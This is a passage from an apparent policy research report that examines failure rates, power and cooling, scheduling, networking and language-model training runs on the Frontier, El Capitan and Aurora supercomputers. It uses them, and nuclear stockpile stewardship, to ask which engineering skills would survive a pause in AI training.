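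The mean time between failures rose from about 15 hours to more than 70, but the average time to recover from a failure stayed about the same despite the crew's experience. The mix of problems also changed, so even a crew that had worked continuously at the same centre had new faults to learn. Software caused about half the failures on Tsubame-3, often through mismatched accelerator drivers, and about a fifth of the software failures had no known cause.

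### Memory errors at three other centres

AI companies mostly use NVIDIA accelerators rather than Frontier's AMD chips, so logs from scientific supercomputers with NVIDIA hardware are also useful. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies three such machines: Delta at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, Polaris at Argonne, and Perlmutter at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center. The logs cover 67.77 million device-hours on 10,693 accelerators. All but 400 are A100s, the generation before the H100.

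The memory in these accelerators can correct a single wrong bit. If two bits are wrong, it can only detect the error, and the program stops. Zhu and colleagues report that the three machines had very different rates of these double-bit errors, with the rate per accelerator 2,556 times as high on Polaris as on Delta.

That comparison is misleading for somebody running a job, because one faulty accelerator can record thousands of errors in a burst but stops the job only once. Counting each burst as one event gives a much smaller difference.

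| Machine | Accelerators | Device-hours (millions) | Double-bit events | Events per million device-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 849 | 7.32 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Polaris | 2,240 | 14.66 | 44 | 3.0 |
| Perlmutter | 7,604 | 45.79 | 77 | 1.7 |

Polaris still had about 11 times Delta's rate, but the ratio is very rough because Delta had only two events. At Perlmutter's rate, a job on 100,000 A100s would have an uncorrectable memory error about every 6 hours, not counting other kinds of fault.

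The errors also came in clusters. If failures were independent and random, the standard deviation of the gaps between them would equal the average gap. On Perlmutter, the average gap between double-bit events was 110 hours and the standard deviation was 199 hours. The usual checkpoint formula doesn't account for clustering, so jobs that use it save too often in quiet periods and too rarely during clusters. Zhu and colleagues recommend adjusting the checkpoint interval as errors appear.

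Corrected errors can serve as a warning. Of the 35 accelerators on Perlmutter that had double-bit errors, 29 also had single-bit errors, often on the same day. But a list of accelerators with past errors would not help much, because most of those affected on Delta had errors for only one to three weeks. Temperature, power draw and utilisation were also poor predictors.

### A100s and H100s on the same machine

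*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) compares 448 A100s on Delta over 895 days with 608 H100s over 146 days. On average, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error every 88,768 hours and an A100 every 283,271 hours, so the H100s had errors 3.2 times as often. (The paper's definition of an uncorrectable error is broader than Zhu and colleagues', because it includes repeated single-bit errors at one location.) Most of the difference comes from the H100's larger memory. Per gigabyte, its average time between errors was only 24% shorter than the A100's.

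The ratio is based on 24 errors in the H100s and 34 in the A100s, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 5. The H100s were also new, so some of their errors may have been early failures, and the gap could narrow as they age.

Other parts of the H100s had far fewer errors than their A100 counterparts. A small control processor on the accelerator had 3,857 errors in the A100s and three in the H100s. NVLink, the connection between accelerators in a node, had 1,922 errors in the A100s and none in the H100s. Cui and colleagues credit better drivers and the GH200 design, which combines an H100 and a main processor in one module. So H100s in ordinary nodes, such as those Meta used for Llama 3, may not share all of this improvement.

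An AI company should not use Delta's error rates to plan a cluster, even one with the same chips. At the rate of Delta's H100s, adjusted for the smaller memory of Meta's H100s, the Llama 3 run would have had about 200 uncorrectable memory errors, but Meta logged 72 interruptions from memory faults. About 98% of the jobs on Delta used four accelerators or fewer, so its logs also contain little evidence about faults that appear only in large jobs.

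Some of the findings should still apply to AI clusters. Delta's staff noticed that errors in the A100's control processor often accompanied heavy machine-learning benchmarks, and nearly all of these errors either recurred or left the accelerator unusable. NVLink errors stopped 43 of the 80 jobs that encountered them, and Cui and colleagues think many of the other jobs were not using the affected link. Tensor parallelism sends data over these links constantly, so large training jobs would probably survive these errors less often.

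Faster repairs also reduce the number of spare accelerators a job needs. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on all 608 H100s. To keep it running 99.9% of the time, the operator needed 5% more accelerators if recovery took 2.2 hours, but only 2% more if it took 5 minutes. The simulation treats every critical error as a node failure, although 95% of the H100 errors were of a type that faulty user code can also cause. A well-tested training program would probably need fewer spares, but slower repairs would still increase the number.

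### Language models on Frontier

Oak Ridge researchers have also used Frontier to study how to train language models. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) started with software that NVIDIA and Microsoft had written for NVIDIA accelerators. They converted its code to AMD's programming system, compiled some parts in advance because compiling them during a run did not work, and worked with AMD's developers to obtain missing libraries. They then used an automated search to try different ways of dividing a 175-billion-parameter model. Many trials ran out of memory, but this happened less often as the search progressed.

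They reached a utilisation of 38.38% with a 22-billion-parameter model, 36.14% with 175 billion parameters and 31.96% with 1 trillion. The first figure is at the bottom of Meta's range for Llama 3, which is a good result for software that had rarely been used at large scale on AMD chips. But these were short performance tests. The trillion-parameter run lasted ten steps, and Dash and colleagues say they did not aim to train the models to completion.

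The larger scaling test used 1,536 MI250X accelerators in 384 nodes, about 4% of Frontier, and the smaller one used 512 in 128 nodes. The abstract lists these as 3,072 and 1,024 MI250X GPUs, but a footnote explains that "GPU" means one die. Each MI250X contains two dies, which software treats as separate accelerators.

One copy of the trillion-parameter model occupied 512 dies. In the first test, the researchers ran two, four and six copies, increasing the batch of training examples in proportion, and the speed per die did not fall. In a second test, they kept the total batch at about 8,000 examples while adding dies. Efficiency was 87.05% for the trillion-parameter model on 3,072 dies and 89.93% for the 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024.

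The same settings would not work for training one model on all of Frontier, so the work would have to be divided differently. Each copy processed 1,600 examples per step, enough to keep the idle time of its 64-stage pipeline to about 4% of the working time. Frontier has room for 147 copies, which would make a batch of about 235,000 examples, or 480 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Dash and colleagues knew of no open language model trained with batches of more than 16 million tokens, and they warn that training can become unstable when batches are too large. If the batch stayed at 8,000 examples, each copy would receive only 54, and its pipeline would spend more time idle than working.

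In *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024), a later project, Yin, Bose and colleagues trained six smaller models on a complete dataset of 15 billion tokens. The data was scientific text about materials, mostly abstracts. A model with 1.7 billion parameters took 4.1 hours on 256 dies, and one with 6.7 billion took 16.5 hours. They found Frontier's network limited compared with those of machines built for AI. In one test of the larger model, communication took about 40% of the running time. They advise splitting a model across as few dies as possible and using the rest to process more data.

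These runs gave the researchers practice in parallelisation and tuning, but very little in handling faults. The 256 dies were in 32 nodes. At the failure rate estimated from the HACC jobs, 32 nodes would have a fault about once every 16 days, so the 16.5-hour run had roughly a 4% chance of having one. Even the 384 nodes of the largest scaling test would have had a fault only about every 32 hours. The two kinds of experience may also have belonged to different people at Oak Ridge, since the two papers on Frontier's faults have no authors in common with either language-model paper.

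## El Capitan: power, scheduling and work under a nuclear test moratorium

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California helps design and maintain American nuclear weapons, and it uses El Capitan almost entirely to simulate them. The machine has 11,104 nodes with four AMD MI300A chips each, and the same Slingshot network as Frontier, so its crew probably deals with similar hardware faults. Livermore has published more about supplying the machine with electricity and sharing it among users than about those faults.

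### Power and cooling

Livermore's computing building opened in 2004 with 12 megawatts of power and had 45 by the time an engineer there described it to Moss in *Cooling exascale*. The laboratory wanted room for a second exascale machine beside El Capitan, and 45 megawatts was too little for both. El Capitan alone can draw 34.8 megawatts at its peak, according to Pankajakshan, Day and colleagues (2026) in *El Capitan Systems Getting Started Guide*.

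Construction crews raised the power supply to 85 megawatts between March 2020 and May 2022. They installed a 115-kilovolt transmission line, substation transformers, switchgear and cooling towers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA Administrator Hruby dedicates LLNL’s new Emergency Operations Center* lists local utilities and the Western Area Power Administration, a federal electricity supplier, among the partners. Two utilities now feed the site in parallel, as Hill (2025) notes in *Scaling El Capitan*.

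The $100 million project finished nine months early, but planning and development had taken more than 15 years. The Department of Energy (2018) was still considering whether it needed a new environmental impact statement. El Capitan's first nodes arrived in March 2024, almost two years after the power was ready. Stewart, Clausen and colleagues estimate in *Grid Accommodation of Dynamic HPC Demand* that power improvements generally have to come 5 to 10 years before a supercomputer and can cost about as much as the machine. If AI sites kept their substations through a pause, a restart would avoid most of that wait.

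The project also raised the building's cooling capacity from 10,000 to 28,000 tons. A ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kilowatts of heat, so the new total is about 98 megawatts, somewhat more than the heat from 85 megawatts of computers. Livermore planned to use cooling water as warm as 32°C, which cooling towers can supply without refrigeration. According to Moss, the engineers aimed to keep total electricity use only 2% above that of the computers themselves, compared with 10–20% above before the upgrade.

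Livermore does not seem to have published measurements of rapid power changes on El Capitan, but it has for an earlier machine, Sequoia. *Data Management and Analysis for Energy Efficient HPC Centers* (Abdulla, Bailey and Weaver, 2015) reports that when staff shut Sequoia down for weekly maintenance, its draw fell from 5.5 megawatts to 0.1 in about 50 seconds. Users' jobs caused more abrupt changes, which OSIsoft, the supplier of Livermore's monitoring software, puts at more than 4 megawatts.

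A crash can change the load even faster. Stewart and colleagues describe a job that crashed on Cielo, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and changed the load by 1.5 megawatts in less than a sixtieth of a second. The voltage changed by about 0.4%. At the Leibniz centre in Germany, a swing of 1.9 megawatts came with a voltage change of 9%. Much of the difference probably comes from the stiffness of the local grid, meaning how well it withstands a sudden change in load.

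For exascale machines, Stewart and colleagues expected power swings of up to 20 megawatts over periods of 15 milliseconds to several seconds. They also surveyed four unnamed American centres, one of which has two utilities, like Livermore, and was preparing for a drop of 25 megawatts in a fraction of a second. Operators can soften such swings with transformers that adjust their voltage automatically, capacitor banks, or nearby generators.

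Utilities also want forecasts. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2013) reported that its electricity supplier wanted to know each hour's average demand at least a day ahead, to within 1 megawatt. Demand is hard to predict when many users share a machine. During March 2023, Frontier's draw ranged from about 2 megawatts to more than 20, according to *Power-Aware Scheduling for Multi-Center HPC Electricity Cost Optimization* (2025).

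A long training run's power use would be easier to forecast by the hour because its average draw is fairly steady, but the power may rise and fall every second or so for months. Los Alamos describes a different pattern in simulations, with power changing in steps as the calculation moves from one phase to the next. Livermore's power engineers would therefore keep working with utilities and voltage equipment, but they probably get less practice with the rapid, regular swings in power of a training run.

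Smoothing the load by limiting each chip's power would not be simple either. When Abdulla and colleagues set the same power limit on many processors, some ran more slowly than others. In a synchronous training run, the slower processors would hold back the whole run.

### How Flux divides the machine

El Capitan uses Flux, a scheduler that Livermore developed itself. In Gibson's *Siting the El Capitan Exascale Supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, the laboratory's chief computing technologist explains that Livermore had decided some years earlier that its older scheduler, Slurm, would be too hard to adapt to future machines, because it treats a computer as a set of largely similar nodes. Flux was already in development when Slurm proved unable to allocate El Capitan's new storage along with its nodes. A user asks for a number of nodes, a time limit and, if necessary, some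 storage. Flux ranks waiting jobs partly by fair share, which means that jobs move up the queue if they come from groups that have recently used less than their share of the machine.

Every job gets its own copy of Flux, which can divide the job's nodes among smaller jobs, and these can run further copies. Auten and Epperly explain in *The Road to El Capitan* that a user with many small simulations can submit one large job and run a scheduler designed for short tasks inside it. The main scheduler then doesn't have to track each simulation. A higher-level scheduler can also move nodes from one of its jobs to another that needs them more.

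When Flux places jobs, it accounts for how much more data traffic the shared file system can handle. Several jobs that read and write heavily could overload the file system if they started together.

The new storage consists of 696 modules called Rabbits. Each holds 18 solid-state drives, two of them spares, and connects directly to about 16 nodes. When a job requests this storage, Flux chooses the nodes and Rabbits together, and HPE's software creates a temporary file system on the Rabbits. The storage can be private to each node, shared across the whole job, or shared across a series of jobs by the same group. When a job ends, the software moves its data to the main file system and frees the Rabbits for other jobs.

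Rabbits make checkpoints much faster. El Capitan's nodes have about 5.7 petabytes of memory in total. At 24 terabytes a second, the lower of two speeds given in Livermore's guide, the Rabbits would save all of that memory in about 4 minutes. The main file system, at 2.6 terabytes a second, would need about 36 minutes.

Livermore has not published El Capitan's failure rate, but the tests on Frontier suggested a failure about every 80 minutes across the whole machine. At that rate, the simple checkpoint formula gives a loss of 31% of running time with the Rabbits and 95% with the main file system. The formula is not reliable at losses as high as 95%, but using the main file system would clearly be unworkable. Real simulations would lose less time because they save much less than the whole memory.

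AI training checkpoints are far smaller. The parameters and optimizer data of Meta's largest Llama 3 model take up about 5.7 terabytes, a thousandth of El Capitan's memory. Livermore's storage engineers may therefore be practising on a harder checkpointing problem than they would face at an AI company.

### Many simulations or one training run

An ordinary job on El Capitan can use at most 4,096 nodes for 24 hours. Those nodes contain 16,384 accelerators, the same number Meta used to train Llama 3. But Meta's published log alone covers 54 days, so under Livermore's normal rules the same run would need at least 54 jobs, each of which would have to wait for nodes.

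Larger jobs need special arrangements. Livermore usually opens a queue for large debugging runs on Thursdays, on request, and it can reserve the entire machine for one group as "dedicated application time". Staff then have to empty the machine. If the time left on the running jobs is spread evenly between zero and 24 hours, nodes will sit idle for an average of 12 hours before the last one is free. A scheduler can fill some of those gaps with short jobs, and staff learn to choose time limits and reservations that make this possible.

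For a training run, the machine has to be cleared of other jobs only once, and after that the staff have almost no queue to manage. They keep enough spare nodes ready, swap them in quickly, and try to place the accelerators that exchange the most data close together on the network. Livermore administrators get plenty of practice at removing bad nodes, but much less at keeping one job running on the remaining nodes for months.

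Livermore's newer work has more in common with AI training. Its ICECap project uses El Capitan to search for better fusion experiments. It runs a large batch of simulations, an AI model chooses promising designs from the results, and the scheduler starts another batch. Large reinforcement-learning systems have a similar loop, so an engineer who had learned to balance ICECap's simulation and AI workloads would probably find parts of that work familiar. One difference is that ICECap's simulations don't all have to wait for one another at every step.

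There appear to be no published figures for how much of El Capitan's time goes to jobs that fill most of the machine. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) highlights three simulations from its early use. Two used 2,048 nodes (18% of the machine) and one used 4,096 (37%). Hill describes scaling tests on about 8,000 and 10,000 nodes. One result at 8,000 was unexpectedly poor, probably because of a single bad node, and the results at 10,000 probably suffered from a known communication problem.

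Faster machines may even reduce the need for very large jobs. In 2018, the largest problem that Livermore's previous machine, Sierra, could run was a simulation of two fluids mixing, which took 4,096 nodes. El Capitan runs it twice as fast on 2,048 nodes, and can run five such jobs at once. Weapons scientists can use that capacity to repeat a simulation with slightly different inputs and see how uncertain the answer is. This is a good use of the computer, but it means the crew has fewer chances to keep the whole machine working on one problem.

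### Practice on a new machine

El Capitan still needed a lot of work after Livermore formally accepted it in October 2024. Until May 2025, programs that ran out of memory could disable their nodes, and administrators had to reboot thousands of nodes a day. Another fault prevented the system from retiring damaged memory, so the same bad memory kept stopping jobs. Pankajakshan and colleagues report that Livermore had fixed both problems by mid-May.

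Large jobs were also difficult to start because thousands of nodes would search the shared file system for the same program files. This could delay the start for hours and make the file system unusable for everyone. Livermore's Spindle software copies the files to the nodes in an orderly way, and a job on the full machine now typically starts in less than two minutes. Restarts on 98,000 accelerators at Meta took up to 10 minutes, so experience with speeding up large job starts would be useful there.

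Some of the practice is with AI software. Spindle can break programs that use PyTorch, a common framework for training neural networks, until someone adjusts it. AMD's library for collective operations in machine learning is very slow on El Capitan's network without a plugin from Amazon. Livermore offers eight settings that speed up this library but slow down the communication software that ordinary simulations use, so whoever maintains the settings has to understand both.

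Experience on earlier machines seems to have made later changes easier. The chief technologist told Gibson that software teams had spent three to five years preparing for Sierra, but only three to five person-months preparing for AMD's accelerators. Hill reports that the effort for four programs fell by factors of 12 to 41.

Only part of this improvement can come from retained skill. Sierra was the first big Livermore machine to rely on accelerators, so programmers there had to rethink code written for ordinary processors. They also adopted RAJA, a software layer that separates the physics from the details of each chip. The later switch to AMD chips was a smaller change, and RAJA handled much of it. An AI company could benefit similarly by keeping its training code portable through a pause, if someone maintained it for new chips.

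### Maintaining weapons without tests

The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992. Its Stockpile Stewardship Program instead funds the simulations, experiments and staff used to maintain its weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, runs the programme through the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories. The programme is probably the closest existing case of a government paying to preserve a technical skill while forbidding the central task.

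The programme has kept code and records from the testing era, and scientists at the three laboratories study how ageing materials behave and estimate whether a weapon would still work. Some of their programs contain millions of lines of code written over 40 years, according to Auten and Epperly. Scientists can compare new versions with records from more than a thousand American tests. In Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024), Livermore's head of weapon simulation says that simulation would also be key if the country had to develop a new weapon quickly. This claim comes from the laboratory that runs the computer, and nobody has checked it with a nuclear explosion.

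JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded in 2009 that the existing warheads could last for decades longer without a loss of confidence in them. But it warned that unstable programmes and a perception that the work was unimportant were threatening the expertise this depended on.

In the same year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described an actual loss of knowledge. NNSA needed to make more Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead, but no longer knew how. It had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Los Alamos later found that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient. The people who made it hadn't known the impurity was important, so better records would not have contained that fact. An AI company that carefully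 archived its code and fault logs could have the same problem if its old runs had depended on a setting or a habit that nobody thought to write down.

The programme also cannot replace the experience of designing a weapon and seeing it tested. Someone who was 30 at the last test is now about 64. Hill's 2025 presentation lists a workforce "new to the nuclear security enterprise" among the challenges facing the deterrent. Stewardship can train new staff, but increasingly their teachers will never have taken part in a test either.

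### Skills that somebody pays for and skills that survive as a by-product

The comparison with an AI pause is limited because stewardship exists to preserve weapons expertise, and NNSA can hire people, plan experiments and buy machines for that purpose. Science centres do not run weather models to keep AI engineers in practice. If a centre could manage with smaller jobs or fewer staff, it would have no reason to refuse the change, even if it removed the experience that an AI restart would need.

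In another respect, the science centres have an advantage. Weapons scientists have not conducted a nuclear test for more than three decades, whereas Livermore's computer engineers still bring up and repair machines with tens of thousands of accelerators. These engineers don't train frontier models, but they can find out every day whether their work was good enough.

Livermore's computing skill is a by-product of stewardship. NNSA wanted weapons simulations, so during the moratorium Livermore installed a series of the world's fastest computers, including Blue Gene, Sequoia, Sierra and El Capitan. A skill maintained as a by-product can evidently last for decades, but only the parts that the main work continues to require are protected. Weapons simulations fit within a 24-hour limit, so Livermore's staff have little reason to learn how to keep a single job running for two months.

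A government could fill that gap by paying for rehearsals. Engineers might run a large training job on meaningless data for a month, handle faults as they occurred, and delete the resulting model. The electricity would be relatively cheap. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) estimates that El Capitan costs $4,392 an hour to power at its benchmark speed, or about $3.2 million for 30 days. The bigder drawback would be using a twelfth of the machine's year, which weapons scientists would want for their own work. A pause agreement that limited training computation would also need an exception to allow the rehearsals.

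## Aurora: a very large network and a slow start

Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois opened its Aurora supercomputer to researchers in January 2025, 19 months after the last node was installed and at least six years later than first planned. Intel and HPE built the machine. It has 10,624 nodes connected by HPE's Slingshot network, each with six Intel accelerators, for a total of 63,744. Each installed node also has eight network cards, which makes 84,992 endpoints before counting storage, though HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise delivers second exascale supercomputer Aurora* (2024) gives 75,000. *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (Ibeid, Sakarda and colleagues, 2025) describes Aurora's network as the largest Slingshot network so far.

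### How data crosses the machine

Aurora's Slingshot network has a dragonfly layout, in which switches form tightly connected groups and every group links directly to every other group. Each of Aurora's 166 compute cabinets is one group, with 64 nodes and 32 switches. Inside a cabinet, a cable joins each pair of switches, and a single optical cable joins each pair of cabinets. Data can therefore reach any node in at most three hops between switches: one in the sender's cabinet, one between cabinets and one in the receiver's cabinet.

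This layout needs few long cables, but the direct link between any two cabinets has little bandwidth. A network card can send 25 gigabytes a second, so the 512 cards in a cabinet can together send 12.8 terabytes a second. The cable to any one other cabinet carries 50 gigabytes a second. If all the nodes in one cabinet sent data to the same distant cabinet by the shortest route, they could use only 1/256 of their combined bandwidth.

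Adaptive routing reduces this problem. When the direct cable is busy, the switches can send a packet through a third cabinet, and they choose a route for each packet separately. For messages that have to arrive in order, the switches can change route only when no earlier data is still on its way to the same destination. A detour uses two long cables instead of one, so many detours reduce the network's capacity.

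Other routes do not help when thousands of nodes send data to one receiver, because every route ends at the same link. Slingshot's switches then identify the traffic causing the queue, slow down its senders and let other packets pass. Ibeid and colleagues write that this leaves unrelated traffic unaffected, but their own test showed delays. They had 3,863 nodes create congestion on purpose while 5,795 others measured the effect. The average delay for a small message rose from 3.1 to 7.1 microseconds, and the delay that only 1% of messages exceeded rose from 5.2 to 55 microseconds. Very short collective operations took 2.4 times as long on average. The test is meant to be harsh, and a training run with a cluster to itself would not compete with other jobs in this way.

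### One bad link

In a gradient sum, no accelerator can have the total until every contribution has arrived. A brief hardware fault can cause a flap, which is a reset of the link between a network card and its switch. The link takes 3 to 5 seconds to recover. Adaptive routing can avoid a bad cable between switches, but the card has only one link to its switch, so the whole job waits for that link to recover.

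If each endpoint link flapped once a year (an illustrative rate), a flap would interrupt a job using all of Aurora about every 6 minutes. If each flap lasted 4 seconds, the job would lose only about 1% of its time. A link that stays up at reduced speed can waste much more time. Slingshot links can keep working with two of their four lanes disabled, which halves their speed. If gradient exchange normally takes a fifth of each training step and has to wait for that link, every step takes 20% longer across the whole machine. The job doesn't crash when this happens, so somebody has to notice that it is running slowly.

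Engineers look for such faults by testing a single node first, then a switch, then a cabinet and finally the whole system. Scripts check the network cards before each job and afterwards remove nodes whose links dropped and came back. Before a large benchmark, staff can put suspect links into maintenance mode so that traffic avoids them. They also compare the nodes' error logs from before and after a run, because a fault in a node's memory or processor can look like a network timeout.

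Ibeid and colleagues reported that a test in which every node sends data to every other reached 229 terabytes a second on 9,658 nodes. That is about a sixth of the nominal capacity between compute cabinets, although the test's main use was to find faults before a benchmark. They also reported a simpler bandwidth test that covered 10,262 nodes, or 96.5% of the machine.

The network then performed well on real calculations, with little or no loss of efficiency in larger runs. On the standard linear-algebra benchmark, Aurora reached 77.4% of its theoretical speed with 5,439 nodes and 78.8% with 9,234. HACC, the cosmology program that Oak Ridge used to find faults on Frontier, ran on 8,192 nodes with 97% of the efficiency it had on 128. But the crew could leave unhealthy nodes out of these tests, and the record benchmark run lasted less than four and a half hours.

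### Chip delays, then 19 months of stabilization

Most of Aurora's delay came before the machine was built, so a better cluster crew could not have prevented it. Tom's Hardware's *Aurora supercomputer is now fully operational, available to researchers* reports that Argonne originally expected the machine in 2018, but Intel discontinued the processors it was going to use. According to The Next Platform, the rise of AI had also made Argonne question the design. Intel switched to a design with accelerators, then fell behind with its 7-nanometre manufacturing process, and the expected date moved to 2021 and then to 2023.

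The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs Aurora, used some of the waiting time to prepare. According to its 2022 annual report, programmers had a 128-node test machine called Sunspot with the same chips and network as Aurora. The dates below come mainly from ALCF's 2023 and 2024 reports.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Last node in place |
| November 2023 | 0.585 exaflop/s on about half the nodes |
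| June 2024 | 1.012 exaflop/s on 87% of the nodes |
| December 2024 | End of acceptance testing |
| January 2025 | Opening to researchers |

Intel's explanation, in a press report that a forum user reposted as *Aurora HPC still coming up short vs Frontier*, listed hardware failures, software bugs, cooling malfunctions, power-supply problems, an unstable network, environmental factors and operator errors. ALCF also mentions work on the flow of data between endpoints. Neither says how long each problem took, so the network's share of the 19 months is unknown. Some science teams started using the machine during this time, in 2023, and their programs helped to expose bugs.

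Argonne's staff had brought large machines into service before. *Aurora Acceptance* (Homerding, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that they extended the software they had used to test the previous machine. The software imitated ordinary use, stressed individual parts as well as the whole system, and tracked faults that returned after an update. Reusing it must have saved some preparation, but acceptance still came about 18 months after installation.

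Livermore accepted El Capitan only about seven months after its first nodes arrived. El Capitan and Aurora both use the Slingshot network, whose early faults Frontier's crew had already met. El Capitan's chips came from AMD, which had also supplied Frontier, while Aurora was the first large installation of Intel's first data-centre graphics processor. This suggests that the new chip accounts for much of the difference in schedule. The evidence is weak because acceptance tests vary and El Capitan still had serious faults until May 2025. Still, a crew restarting AI training on an unfamiliar chip should probably plan for something closer to Aurora's schedule.

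Aurora remained unstable after acceptance. ALCF's *Early User Notes and Known Issues* warns that network and node faults can make nodes unreachable during a job. It suggests saving a checkpoint every 30 to 60 minutes if checkpoints are slow, and recommends chains of jobs that restart automatically. If a checkpoint takes two minutes, the usual formula for checkpoint intervals implies that this advice would suit jobs that fail every 4 to 15 hours. ALCF does not appear to have published Aurora's actual failure rate.

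### Training language models on Aurora

Argonne had ambitious plans for AI from the start. HPCwire's *Aurora's 10,624 Blades in Place as Exascale System Nears Completion* (2023) describes a plan for AuroraGPT, a science model with a trillion parameters. ALCF's *AuroraGPT* later gave a range from 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters. The models the team has trained at length are smaller. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of models with 2 billion and 20 billion parameters, and an earlier presentation, also called *AuroraGPT*, covers one with 7 billion.

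A separate team at Intel trained the Mula models, described in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026). A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Accelerators | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
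| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 | 2 | 384 | Finished |
| AuroraGPT-2B | 2 | 7.77 | 1,536 | Finished |
| AuroraGPT-20B | 20 | No total published | 1,536 and 3,072 | No finish reported by June 2026 |
| Mula-1B | 1.3 | 4 | 1,536 | Finished |
| Mula-7B | 6.9 (1.3 in use per token) | 4 | 1,536 | Finished |
| Mula-20B, 100B and 220B | 20, 100 and 220 (2.4, 7.6 and 10 in use) | 0.1 each | 1,536 | Stopped as planned |

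The teams count each accelerator's two tiles separately, as Oak Ridge did with Frontier's dies, so their device counts are twice the number of accelerators. Neither team reports utilisation or a full count of interruptions.

These runs lasted much longer than the language-model runs on Frontier, where the longest complete run used 15 billion tokens. But none of the runs in the table used more than 5% of Aurora. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, AuroraGPT-2B needed about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model. The 256 nodes it trained on would fit in four of Aurora's 166 cabinets, so training at this size hardly tests the long cables.

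Vooturi and colleagues tested the network harder by running their 220-billion-parameter model on up to 6,144 accelerators. At that size, efficiency was about 90% of what it had been on 192 accelerators. Most of the loss had appeared by about 770. To check whether uneven work among the experts was responsible, they gave every expert the same number of tokens, and saw a similar drop. However, the batch of training examples grew with the number of accelerators, which makes high efficiency easier to achieve.

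They also found that sending each token to all the tiles in the group took less time than sending it only to the tiles that needed it, which are those holding its chosen experts. Sending to all the tiles moved more data, but Intel's communication library handled the regular pattern better. An engineer using another library would have to measure this again.

Argonne's usual way of sharing the machine caused a different problem by encouraging very large batches. INCITE, a Department of Energy programme that awards time for large projects, favours jobs on at least 20% of Aurora, or about 2,000 nodes. If each tile processed two examples, as in the AuroraGPT-2B run, 2,000 nodes would make a batch of about 390 million tokens. Foreman and colleagues warn against very large batches, as Dash's group did on Frontier. Even with batches of 50 million tokens, only one of the five optimizers Foreman's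 group compared stayed stable with a low error, and that one failed in tests of models with 80 billion parameters or more.

Bad nodes killed at least five of the team's production jobs in two weeks. In response, the team wrote software that uses the logs to identify the failed node, swaps in a spare and restarts the job. It requests about 2% more nodes than the job needs, compared with about 0.4% at ByteDance. Argonne may be more cautious, or its nodes may fail more often.

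Silent hangs were harder to fix because Intel's communication library ignored the time limit that should have stopped a stuck job. The team instead used software that killed any job that printed nothing for a set time. On 23 May 2026, a job stopped after 37 steps and sat idle for half an hour. The software then killed it, replaced a node without any evidence that it was the faulty one, and restarted training, which continued until the job's time ran out. This method is much cruder than Meta's tool for tracing which accelerator is holding up the rest.

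Another fault came from rounding, not the network. The team had stored the parameters as 16-bit numbers, which near 1.0 are about 0.008 apart. Updates to one set of parameters were about 0.000016, so rounding erased them all. The other parameters changed and the training error looked reasonable, but the model's test scores stayed near chance for more than 17,000 steps. Simulation specialists know about rounding errors, but to catch this one they would also have had to test what the model had learned.

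### Slingshot and the networks of AI clusters

Many AI clusters use InfiniBand, a network designed for fast communication between servers, or RoCE, which carries InfiniBand's communication method over Ethernet. Meta used RoCE to train its largest Llama 3 model. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) argues that RoCE is badly suited to very large clusters because it relies on the network to deliver every packet, in order.

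A RoCE switch that is running out of space signals its neighbour to stop sending, so that no packets are lost. The neighbour may then fill up as well and delay traffic bound elsewhere. Ordinary Ethernet switches send each data stream along one path to keep its packets in order. With four equal paths, two streams have a 25% chance of sharing one, and each then gets half the bandwidth. Hoefler and colleagues helped write a competing standard, so they have a reason to stress these weaknesses.

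That standard, Ultra Ethernet, lets the sender change a number in each packet's header so that successive packets take different paths. Collisions still happen, but they are brief. Slingshot also spreads packets over many paths, but its switches choose the paths. Ultra Ethernet requires much less of the switches, so it can run on ordinary Ethernet equipment.

HPE and Intel were among the five companies that began work on Ultra Ethernet in early 2022. By January 2023, the group had decided to combine features from supercomputing with data-centre methods for security and congestion. Ultra Ethernet's rules for handling messages draw heavily on Portals 4, an earlier specification for supercomputer networks. It also uses libfabric, the software interface through which programs on Aurora reach Slingshot. Slingshot already had two of Ultra Ethernet's optional features, resending a damaged packet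 over a single link and transmitting only when the next device has room, but Ultra Ethernet may have taken them from elsewhere.

The standard's first version concentrates on fat trees, in which data moves up through layers of switches until it reaches one that leads down to the destination. The consortium did not test dragonfly networks. An engineer who had spent years balancing traffic between Aurora's cabinets would therefore have to learn a different layout, even if the new cluster's software interface was familiar.

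### Which network skills carry over

Much of the detailed daily work on Aurora is specific to HPE's equipment. Staff reserve bandwidth for different kinds of traffic, interpret the network cards' error counters and decide how often the management software should recalculate routes. Foreman and colleagues say that the settings for collective operations also need retuning for each combination of model, hardware and software version. NVIDIA's communication library has its own settings, which an engineer from Aurora would have to learn.

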